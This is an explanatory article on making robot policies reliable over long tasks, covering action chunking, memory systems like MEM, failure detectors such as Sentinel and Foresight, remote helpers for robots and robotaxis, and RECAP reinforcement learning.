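| Tasks | Current image only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic, transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |

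A fixed delay is enough on the Libero tasks but falls well short when the robot has to hang up a tool. According to Lazzati and colleagues, the rest of the gain arises because a chunked policy learns to predict each movement from images of many different ages, so it behaves like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel out. The random delay also trains the policy on images of many ages and recovers nearly all of the gain. Training several separate policies and combining them raised the transport score from 12.6% to 41.5%.

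They repeated the comparison on a real Franka arm, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 attempts per policy. The tasks were putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup. The policy that used only the current image did badly, the one with a fixed delay did better, and the one with a random delay matched or beat the one that used chunks. But when the robot had to output 50 to 60 movements a second instead of the usual 15 to 20, the delayed policies did worse than the one that used chunks.

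### Pauses that a policy cannot time

Some of what looks like accumulated error comes from pauses in the demonstrations. When people demonstrated opening a drawer in Lazzati's data, they paused for several steps at the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image cannot determine how long it has already waited. At each step it waits or moves with some probability, so it can leave at the wrong moment. A policy that predicts a chunk of several actions at once can avoid this problem if the chunk contains the whole pause.

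In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how the demonstrator affects robot policies on four simulated tasks. They trained policies on human demonstrations and on demonstrations from a program that chose actions based only on the current situation (or the current and previous ones). With human data, carrying out several steps before replanning worked best. With the program's data, the best policies replanned at every or nearly every step. When they added pauses and hidden plans to the program for a task in which the robot attaches a table leg, carrying out more steps before replanning was again better.

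The researchers also looked for accumulated error directly. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, carrying out four steps at a time was still best, which fits the theory that chunks limit drift when data are scarce. With 200 or more demonstrations, the effect was small. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each adding 40 expert corrections to failed attempts, fixed missed insertions but didn't stop the robot from repeatedly lining up with the table leg without grasping it. The corrections came from an expert with the same hidden habits, so they may have reinforced the confusion.

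This suggests a different remedy, giving the policy more of the past. Zeng and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to tip a single pill out of a bottle and to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper. A policy that used two recent images did best when it carried out eight steps at a time, with success rates of 75% and 80% on the two tasks. One that used eight images did best with two steps at a time, and succeeded 90% and 85% of the time. Each setting had only 20 attempts, so the margins of error overlap heavily and the improvement could be luck. The finding that a policy with more memory does best with shorter chunks is more convincing, because it appeared in both tasks and in all four simulated ones. Twelve images did worse than eight in both tasks, probably because a longer history needs more training data.

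None of these experiments varied the length of a real robot's job or measured how errors build up over an hour of housework. The εT² and 1.05^T results give reason to expect trouble in long jobs, but the evidence from real robots comes mostly from short ones, such as moving carrots or pills. In those short jobs, much of the trouble came from policies that had no record of what they had just done.

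## Planning and memory in long tasks

The lack of a record of earlier steps does more harm as a job gets longer. An object resting on a table is normal before the robot tries to grasp it, a sign of a missed grasp just after the robot tries to lift it, and correct once the robot has put it down. The camera image can be the same in all three cases. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Foresight* to explain why long tasks are hard to monitor.

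Suppose a robot is looking for bread in a kitchen with eight cupboards and closes each one after looking inside. It needs 4.5 tries on average if it keeps a record of where it has looked, and eight if it picks a cupboard at random each time. A trained policy without such a record may do worse than random choice, because it tends to produce the same movement from the same image and can make the robot open the same empty cupboard repeatedly.

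In their MEM research, Torne and colleagues measured this effect with π0.6, a memoryless successor to π0.5. In one test, the robot watched a person hide an object in one of four drawers, then picked the right drawer about 25% of the time, no better than guessing. It also did no better than chance at deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder. When picking up a chopstick from a table at an unfamiliar height, it tended to miss in the same way each time.

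One remedy is to feed the policy every image since the job began, but 15 minutes of video from four cameras, at one frame a second, comes to 3,600 images, and a robot has only a few hundred milliseconds to process them before its next movement. A longer history can also make a policy worse. In smooth recordings the next movement usually resembles the last one, so a policy given its past movements may learn to continue them and pay too little attention to the scene. Torne's *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation* (2026) attributes the lack of memory in most robot policies, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T, to these two problems.

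### A slow planner and a fast controller

Robots usually handle long jobs by dividing the work between two models. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a 2022 Google system. A language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, like getting a rag and going to the spill, and other software turned each step into movement.

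In π0.5 and π0.6, one network does both planning and control, but it plans less often. After choosing a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", it outputs successive chunks of movement, each based on new images, until it plans again. It then keeps the same subtask if the plate is still on the counter, but if the plate is in the gripper, the next subtask might be to put it in the sink.

The two parts run at different speeds because their decisions stay valid for different lengths of time. "Pick up the plate" remains the right subtask for several seconds, but the gripper needs new commands many times a second. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second. The language models tested in the study could produce one every two and a half to five seconds.

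The split also reduces the number of demonstrations needed. A policy that has learned fifty short jobs can be used in a very large number of long ones, and nobody has to record each combination from start to finish. But dividing the work doesn't by itself give the robot a memory.

### Notes and video in MEM

Physical Intelligence added Multi-Scale Embodied Memory (MEM) to its π0.6 model and published the method in March 2026. MEM keeps the last few seconds as video and everything older as text.

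The planner keeps short text notes on what has happened so far. Each time it runs, it receives the instruction, the current images and the existing notes, and outputs the next subtask and updated notes. For example, after the robot has put a plate away and picked up a bowl, the notes mention both. The planner also shortens the notes. Once a light green, a dark blue and a yellow bowl are all in the top right cupboard, it only needs to note that three bowls are there.

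To teach the planner to write such notes, Torne and colleagues started with recordings in which each subtask was already labeled. They gave an ordinary language model the list of subtasks, each marked as a success or a failure, and asked it to summarize whatever still mattered for the rest of the job. They then trained the planner to produce these summaries.

A simpler version that kept a running list of every subtask so far, instead of shortening its notes, did much worse. People recording demonstrations usually pick up a bowl at the first attempt, so "pick up the bowl" usually appears only once per demonstration in the training data. A robot that keeps fumbling the bowl can add that line four times in a row, producing a list unlike any in the planner's training data. This is another case of distribution shift, here in the robot's own notes. MEM avoids it because its notes don't change until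 the bowl is in the gripper.

Notes are a poor way to record details such as how a chopstick slipped, so the control part receives recent video. In the main training it got six images, one second apart, and for some tasks the researchers later extended this to 18 images covering 54 seconds. To keep this fast, MEM makes fewer comparisons than a standard vision network, which cuts images into patches and compares every patch with every other. For 18 images of 1,000 patches each, the standard method would take 324 million comparisons per layer. MEM takes about 18 million, because it compares patches only within each image, except that in every fourth layer it also compares each patch with the patch in the same position at other times. It then passes on only the result for the current image, so the rest of the policy has no more to process than it would without memory.

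Torne and colleagues tested MEM on two kinds of job that can need up to 15 minutes of memory. One was the recipe-fetching test, which used five of the 42 recipes from the training data. The other was cleaning a kitchen, including wiping the counter, putting food in the fridge and washing dishes. Each policy had ten attempts at each recipe or task. MEM did significantly better than the version of π0.6 without memory, which struggled.

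Both kinds of memory helped. Without the video memory, the robot sometimes kept washing a plate or wiping a surface indefinitely because it could not tell how long it had been doing so. The notes let it keep its place in the recipe and close the doors it had opened.

These scores give one point for each item fetched or chore done, and a typical recipe has six or seven points. A robot that fetches six of seven items scores 86%, even though a person must still fetch the last one. The tests are therefore decent evidence that memory helps, but only weak evidence of how often the robot would finish an entire job alone.

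Memory also helped in short tasks where the robot had to change its approach after a failure. When the robot missed the chopstick or pulled the fridge door on the hinge side, a person took over and showed the correct movement. The researchers then trained π0.6 on these corrections with and without memory. The version with memory had the failed attempt in its recent video, so it could learn what to do after that particular failure. *[Paper Notes] MEM* (2026), a reader's summary of the research, puts the gain at about 62% for the fridge and 11% for the chopstick. One failed pull practically shows which side of the fridge door opens, but a missed chopstick is harder to correct because the gripper may have been too high or a little to one side.

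Adding memory didn't reduce performance on tasks that don't need it, such as folding shirts or building boxes. Torne and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training data, which included internet videos and recordings that varied widely in speed and quality. When they added video memory only in the final training for a task, the robot used it much less.

The weakness of written notes is that entries can be false. If the planner records that the robot has salted the soup when the salt went on the floor, later decisions will rely on that error. The accuracy of the notes therefore depends on how well the robot detects its own failures.

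*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also combines a planner that updates written notes with a VLA that carries out subtasks, and reports fewer skipped steps in simulation and on real robots. *Mem4Act* (2026) instead compresses the robot's history into a fixed number of numerical slots spread across the whole job. In training, the model must use these slots to answer questions about the past and reconstruct features of earlier images. Such a memory can hold details that are hard to put into words, but engineers can't read it to find out where a job went wrong, as they can with MEM's notes.

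### Ending each skill where the next can begin

A robot with a sound plan and accurate notes can still fail if one skill leaves an object badly placed for the next, such as a pan with its handle against the wall. Agia's thesis addresses this problem with a method called STAP.

Researchers train each skill separately, without reference to what comes before or after. For each one they also train a function Q, which estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from a given starting situation if the robot performs it in a particular way. Another model predicts the situation that the skill will leave behind. When a job requires several skills in a row, the method searches for the combination of ways to perform them that gives the highest value of

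Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₙ

where each Q after the first uses the situation predicted at the end of the previous skill.

Suppose a robot can put a pan down with its handle against the wall, which works 99% of the time, or with its handle facing out, which works 97% of the time. Picking the pan up again succeeds 60% of the time if the handle is against the wall and 98% if it faces out. A robot that considers one skill at a time puts the handle against the wall and completes both steps 59% of the time. A robot that searches for the pair of skills with the highest combined chance of success turns the handle out and completes both 95% of the time. Neither skill needs further training, and the same search works for combinations that nobody has practised.

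Agia's simulation experiments support using this product to estimate the whole task's chance of success, and the thesis extends the method to a real robot. The main weakness is that every step after the first relies on a predicted situation, so prediction errors can build up along the chain. A Q function can also produce a confident estimate for a situation unlike anything in its training, which Agia addresses by estimating uncertainty.

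The thesis then connects the method to instructions in ordinary language with a system called Text2Motion. A language model suggests sequences of skills, and the Q functions screen out those the robot couldn't physically carry out. Agia found this screening necessary for tasks where one step constrains the geometry of another, as with the pan. The language model also predicts what the finished scene should look like, which gives the robot a reliable stopping point.

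STAP needs a separate estimate for every skill, but a large VLA has no clear boundaries between its skills. VLA developers mostly handle transitions between skills through training data, as Tommoro did with its recordings of continuous work.

### A kitchen run of 61 actions

In the best-known long run by a humanoid, shown in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026), the robot unloads a dishwasher, walks across a full-sized kitchen to put the dishes in cupboards, then reloads the dishwasher and starts it. The run takes four minutes and 61 actions, and Figure says nobody steered the robot or stepped in. The robot closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full, and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot.

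Figure's Helix 02 has three levels of control. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and any spoken or written request, and sets goals such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. It passes these goals as numbers rather than words to System 1, which combines them with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints to set target positions for the whole body 200 times a second. System 0 handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

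The run shows that one system can put 61 actions in the right order while walking and balancing. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because Figure doesn't report how many attempts the robot made. If each action succeeded independently 99% of the time, the robot would finish about 54% of attempts. If each succeeded 95% of the time, it would finish about 4%. Even if the video shows the first attempt, one success is compatible with a true completion rate as low as 5%.

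The task also required fairly little memory. The robot could see what it had already done from the empty rack and the full cupboard, whereas salt dissolved in a soup leaves no visible trace. Figure reports that the robot kept track of the task for minutes, but doesn't explain how it stores that information.

BEHAVIOR-1K is a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which a robot has to move through a home as well as handle objects. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a version of π0.5, based on the best entry in the benchmark's competition, on four of these tasks. Successful runs took 8,557 steps on average, 34 times as many as on LIBERO-Long, a common test of long tabletop tasks. At 30 to 50 steps a second, that is only three to five minutes of movement, far less than an evening's housework. Even so, the longer runs made it harder for software to predict whether a run would fail. The team's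 own detector had a balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, of 78% on BEHAVIOR-1K and 94% on LIBERO-Long.

### Language models at the controls

Until recently, general language models could plan a robot's work but needed another program to move the robot. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that the best model they tested completed 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it had to direct the arm's movements itself. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Williams, it could control robots by giving exact positions for the gripper.

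In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested nine models on ten tasks. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs at a task, and only the notes and code it wrote during practice carried over. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

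OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra's true success rate probably lies between about 51% and 70%. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, but in only 31 of 70 attempts at the other tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at putting a dish in a dishwasher, the nine models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

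The language models could work out a sum or a chess move and carry it out, but they did badly at loading dishes and laundry, where the hard part is handling the objects. VLAs usually have almost the opposite difficulty.

Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in XDOF's tests.

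Speed remains a serious problem. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one attempt in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. That is roughly three minutes and $11.50 per attempt, so most of the time and money goes on failures. Playground projects that at the pace of improvement since September, the model would finish nine in ten within a year, but that pace is based on only three months of data.

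Language models also need a record of what they have done. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a robot had to put blocks into a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four with a history of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. Four layouts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the behaviour matches what Torne and colleagues saw with the chopstick.

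A language model can plan while a VLA moves the robot. Berman and colleagues found that this works far better than having the language model control the robot directly. On tasks the VLA could already do, the combination did slightly worse than the VLA alone, because the language model sometimes interfered when it shouldn't have. On tasks the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest language models improved the results. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on board, so a robot without a small onboard policy would have no controller if its internet connection failed.

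## Detecting failures, retrying and calling for help

Even a robot with a good plan and accurate notes will sometimes drop a sock. To carry on alone, it has to notice the failure, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. The robots that kept pulling at the hinge side of the fridge door got stuck because they kept choosing the same response. The motor-wiring station that Kim and colleagues tested didn't notice its failures, because its software classed both failed cables as in place. The check after a retry can fail in a similar way. If a shadow makes a loose cable look seated, a check with the same camera will probably give the same wrong result after a second attempt.

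Some errors are easy to reverse. If a robot fails to grasp a sock, the sock is still on the floor and the robot has lost a few seconds. A broken glass or a burnt pan can't be undone, and noticing it only helps to limit the damage. Many household errors can be reversed for a while. A robot that forgets to flip a grilled cheese sandwich can still save it after two minutes, but probably not after five. A glass knocked off a kitchen counter reaches the floor in less than half a second, so the robot has to avoid knocking it off.

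### What one retry buys

Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of attempts, detects 95% of its failures and retries a job at most once. In 1,000 jobs, it fails an average of 100 first attempts and detects 95 of those failures. The retry succeeds in 85.5 of those 95 cases, which raises the overall success rate to about 98.6%. Of the 14.5 jobs that still go wrong, 9.5 failed twice and five failed without the robot detecting it.

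One retry per step would raise the robot's chance of finishing a chain of 20 such steps from 12% to 75%.

A second retry raises the success rate to 99.4%, but further retries add almost nothing. The limit is about 99.45%, because the robot never retries a failure it hasn't detected. If it detected 99% of failures instead of 95%, the limit would be 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, which is often too optimistic. A policy that misses a chopstick because the table is higher than usual will probably miss it again. If retries work only half the time, the overall success rate is 94.8%. The calculation also assumes that every failure is reversible. If one failure in ten breaks something, the success rate with one retry is 97.7%, and breakages become the most common remaining failure.

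Some evidence about repeated failure comes from paying customers. The start-up Weave runs laundry-folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote staff who step in when needed. In Physical Intelligence's February report, Weave counted how often its robots missed two or more grasps in a row. Including Weave's own recordings in the model's general training cut these runs of misses by 42% per load and interventions by half. Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders, reports that the newer model also chooses from a wider range of recovery strategies in unusual cases, but gives no figures.

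### Missed failures and false alarms

A failure detector is a program that turns the robot's camera images or planned movements into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that were going well.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as robots fail less often. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. If the robot fails one time in ten, 1,000 jobs produce 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If it fails one time in a hundred, they produce about 10 correct alarms and 50 false ones. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Looking at the table again takes a second or two, while calling a person takes up minutes of their time. An unnecessary retry can do harm, since a robot that picks up a correctly placed glass might drop it.

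Detectors that raise an alarm when camera images look unlike the training data can mistake successes for failures. Agia tested three such detectors in simulation on a policy that controls two mobile arms closing a box. When the boxes' proportions differed from those in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but all three detectors flagged every success as a failure. General-purpose robots regularly encounter unfamiliar objects, so a detector of this kind would often stop them unnecessarily.

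Agia's own detector, Sentinel, looks for two kinds of failure. One is erratic behaviour, such as wavering between going left and right around an obstacle. Suppose a policy outputs a chunk of 16 movements, carries out eight and then outputs another 16. The last eight movements of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, and in a normal run they mostly agree. Two chunks can still differ by chance if both ways round the obstacle are good, so Sentinel samples many chunks each time and measures how far their distribution has shifted over the shared moments. It adds up these shifts over the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

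Agia ran the policy on jobs it could do and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of the successful runs stayed under, so the method needs no examples of failure. By a standard statistical argument, future successful runs in the same conditions will then rarely trigger an alarm. But the real robot had only ten calibration runs. An eleventh run of the same kind has a one-in-eleven chance of scoring highest, so ten runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%, even with the threshold at the highest calibration score.

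The consistency check often misses a policy that stalls or puts an object in the wrong place, because its action chunks still agree with one another. In simulation, the check caught only 44% of such failures. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a general vision-language model, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is still making progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a stalled robot. When given a single image instead of video, it classed every run as a failure. Together the two checks caught 93% of the stalled or misdirected runs, and the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

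Agia then tested Sentinel on a real robot tucking in a chair, using ten successful runs and ten failed ones:

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

With only ten trials, the margins of error are wide. The experiment dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better and respond faster. The more lasting limitation is that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and does not predict them. Detecting a failure within ten seconds is soon enough when a robot is handling a chair, but much too late when it is handling a glass.

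### Using predictions of what comes next

Foresight, a detector that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a world model, which is a network trained to predict what will happen next. Before each chunk of movement, the world model receives the last few camera images and the planned movements. It outputs 1,408 numbers that summarise how the scene should look afterwards. A second, much smaller network takes all the predictions since the start of the run, in order, and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.

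The researchers trained the smaller network on whole runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when a run went wrong. They set the alarm threshold from successful runs, as Agia did, but let it vary during the job.

They tested Foresight on three simulated benchmarks against five settings of four earlier methods. ManiSkill-Long includes jobs such as stacking six cubes. Scores are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

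| Benchmark | Average steps per successful run | Foresight | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 94% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 80% | 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 78% | 64% |

The scores varied by six to ten points between repeats on the first two benchmarks, so those leads could be due to chance. The lead on BEHAVIOR-1K, whose tasks include cooking hot dogs in a microwave, is more convincing. But 78% is low for unsupervised work. If it means the detector catches 78% of failures and wrongly flags 22% of successes, then one retry in the earlier example raises success only from 90% to 97%. The robot would also redo 198 of its 900 good first attempts, and some of those repeats would fail.

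On real robots, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each method scored a failed run higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Foresight's rate was between 0.79 and 0.93 with four different policies, and the best earlier method beat it on one of them. A version that judged each moment separately, ignoring the order of events, had a rate between 0.50 and 0.59, so detecting a failure evidently depends a lot on what the robot has already done.

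The detector doesn't always transfer from one policy to another. It scored 0.94 when trained on runs by π0.5 and tested on runs by an older policy called ACT, but only 0.56, barely above chance, when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from its mistakes. For example, if it is told to pick up a toy lion and then a banana, it might miss the lion, take the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained on ACT, which seldom recovers, may treat that as a failure. A company that improves its robot's recovery skills may therefore have to retrain the detector too.

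Foresight also needs a lot of computing power. Each check takes 183 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. That fits easily between chunks of movement, but a household robot can't carry such a chip, and Zhang and colleagues list the computing demand among the method's main limitations.

### Calling a person

When retries fail, the robot can call a remote helper. It should first reach a safe state, for instance by putting down whatever it is holding. It then sends its images and a description of the problem, and software passes the call to an available helper. The helper might give advice ("the door opens on the left") or steer the robot through the difficult part. The robot then resumes its task, and its developer can use the correction as training data.

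Driverless taxis provide the most experience with robots that call remote helpers. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about these helpers to seven companies. According to Waymo's reply, its helpers don't watch particular cars. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and software assigns the request to a helper certified to handle it. The tasks range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, which the car can reject. Answers take seconds, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives.

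Delay matters less when a remote helper gives advice than when the helper steers. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, which lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, caps the speed at 10 mph. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a person steering a robot's gripper would see the effect of each command half a second late, by which time a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second would have travelled 10 centimetres. So it is usually better for the helper to choose the action and for the robot's own policy to carry it out.

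Remote helpers also make mistakes. Markey's report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it incorrect information. The car acted on that information, although the companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice.

A person remotely helping a home robot can see inside the house, including medicines on the counter and anyone in the kitchen. Robotaxi companies have dealt with a milder version of this problem. In its reply to Markey, Zoox states that its helpers cannot see riders' personal information and must not take sensitive material out of the operations centre, while Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor. Home robots could reduce the exposure by sending a few still images instead of live video, or by asking the owner before connecting. But these measures make helping slower, and a helper who steers the robot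 needs to see more than one who answers a question. 1X will have to deal with privacy in practice because it uses remote operators for its home humanoid NEO.

### How many robots one person can serve

If each robot calls for help twice an hour and each call takes three minutes, a robot uses six minutes of a helper's time per hour. One person could then serve at most ten robots, and only if the calls never overlapped. In practice some calls do overlap, and robots have to wait.

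The table uses a standard queueing model. It assumes that each robot works for an average of 27 minutes before calling for help, that a call takes an average of three minutes, and that both times vary at random. A robot that never had to wait for an operator would work 90% of the time.

| Helpers | Robots | Average wait per call | Share of time each robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.6 minutes | 86% |
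| 1 | 8 | 3.8 minutes | 80% |
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 minutes | 75% |
| 10 | 80 | 22 seconds | 89% |

Ten people sharing 80 robots have the same load per person as one person with eight. But a robot that calls for help waits 22 seconds instead of nearly four minutes, because when one helper is busy, another is often free. The 80 robots work almost as much as if each had its own helper. A large company can therefore use fewer helpers per robot than a small one, even if its robots are no better.

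The length of each call matters as much as the number of calls. If each robot still called twice an hour but needed only 20 seconds of help each time, one person could support at most 90 robots instead of ten. This is another reason to prefer quick advice over steering.

Waymo reported about 70 helpers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per helper. I estimate that about 17 to 23 of those 43 were on the road at any given time. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 190 miles per car per day, which takes 10 to 13 hours if cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour while working. With 400,000 rides a week, helpers' total time on duty came to less than two minutes per ride.

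The fleet has grown since then. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, uses recall filings to put it at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, with six million driverless miles a week. The number of helpers dates from February, so the current ratio of vehicles to helpers is uncertain. Waymo says that requests for help per mile have fallen over time. In China, according to Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles and have since relaxed the rule, so a low ratio can reflect the law as well as the technology.

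Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that none of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles need help. Without that figure, it is impossible to calculate an MTBI for driverless taxis. The ratio of helpers to cars is a poor substitute because it also depends on how long calls take, how many cars are parked and how long the company is willing to let cars wait for help.

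Calls for help can also arrive together because they share a cause, which the queueing model leaves out. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The backlog left some cars waiting in already jammed traffic, and Waymo paused its service in the area.

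Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalling of Waymo's taxis during a power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Some stalled taxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, so helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear the jam. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to ask for help less often. In its reply, Zoox describes taking some robotaxis out of service when its helpers are too busy.

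A warehouse robot fleet could face the same problem when a supplier changes its packaging or after a faulty software update. Every robot would then fail at the same step within minutes, and a team sized for ordinary days would fall far behind. A taxi can usually pull over, which is a fairly good way to wait for help. Before lighting the stove, a cooking robot would need an equally safe way to wait.

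## Improving reliability by practising the task

Every call to a remote helper costs money, but it also produces a recording of a mistake and its correction. Developers can train the next version on these recordings, and on the robot's own successes and failures, so that it needs help less often.

### Where demonstrations stop helping

The simplest way to improve a policy is to record more demonstrations, which works well at first but then brings smaller gains. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites policies that learned from more than 5,000 demonstrations and still hung a T-shirt on a hanger in only about 75% of attempts. The paper attributes this to the recordings, which show so few mistakes that adding more mostly repeats situations the policy already handles. In DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes show a recovery from a mistake.

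Imitation also limits speed, because a policy that copies people steering a robot will copy their slow pace. They work slowly because the equipment gives them little sense of touch and responds with a delay.

Corrections improve a policy more than the same number of demonstrations, as the theory behind DAgger predicts, because they cover the situations that the policy itself gets into. *I3L* (2026) compared the two on eight tasks for mobile robots that use their whole bodies. The policies began with an average success rate of 25.6%. Another 100 demonstrations per task raised it to 58.3%, while 100 corrections, recorded by operators over four rounds of retraining, raised it to 93.9%. The corrections may have taken more working time, because the operator also has to watch the robot between mistakes, but the gap of 36 points is still large.

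How the operator corrects the robot also matters. Hu and colleagues ask operators to step in when a failure looks close, move the robot back to a position it knows, and then complete the step. Moving back is easier to learn than rescuing a bad attempt, because a shirt can lie on the table in many ways that allow a fresh start, while only a few positions count as properly on the hanger. On three real tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box), this method beat the previous best with about a tenth of the data collection. The robots had learned to retry, and their success rate rose with the number of retries they made.

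Operator corrections also have limits. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) notes that taking over in mid-movement disrupts the job, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to make the robot faster. Once the robot folded shirts nearly as fast as the operator could steer it, the operator had trouble providing useful corrections.

### How RECAP turns attempts into training data

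RECAP is a training method that combines demonstrations and corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves from the results of its own attempts. Physical Intelligence published it in November 2025 together with π∗0.6, a version of its π0.6 model adapted for this training.

The company first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one job, such as making espresso, to get a policy that is good enough to practise. The robot then attempts the job hundreds of times, sometimes without interference and sometimes with an operator who takes over when something goes wrong. After each run a person decides whether it succeeded, and people also reset the scene.

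Software turns that verdict into a reward r for every step of the run:

- 0 at the last step, if the run succeeded
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large number
- −1 at every other step

Adding up the rewards from a given moment to the end of a successful run gives minus the number of steps that were left. The value V of a situation o is the average of that total over the ways the run might continue:

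V(oₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T]

The value therefore reflects both speed and the risk of failure. If the robot is 1,000 steps from finishing (20 seconds at 50 steps a second) and is certain to succeed, the value is −1,000. If it instead has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and a failure scores −10,000 in total, the value is about −1,900.

Nobody can calculate these averages directly, so Physical Intelligence trains a second network, the value function, to predict them from the camera images and the instruction. It learns from all the runs so far, good and bad. Like the failure detectors in the previous section, the value function can detect when a run is going wrong. RECAP uses it only in training, so it doesn't slow the robot at work.

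The next quantity is the advantage, which measures whether an action turned out better or worse than expected:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

During practice, n is 50 steps, or one second. If the value rises from −1,000 to −950 in that second, the robot is on schedule and the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0. If the value rises to −900, the robot has made twice the expected progress and the advantage is +50. If the robot crumples the sleeve it had just folded and the value falls to −1,300, the advantage is −350.

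The advantage also helps find the cause of a failure that shows up late. If a robot grips a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine) at a bad angle, it will struggle several seconds later to lock it into the machine. A good value function will have learned that such grips usually end badly, so the value falls at the moment of the grip. This works only if the bad angle is visible in the images.

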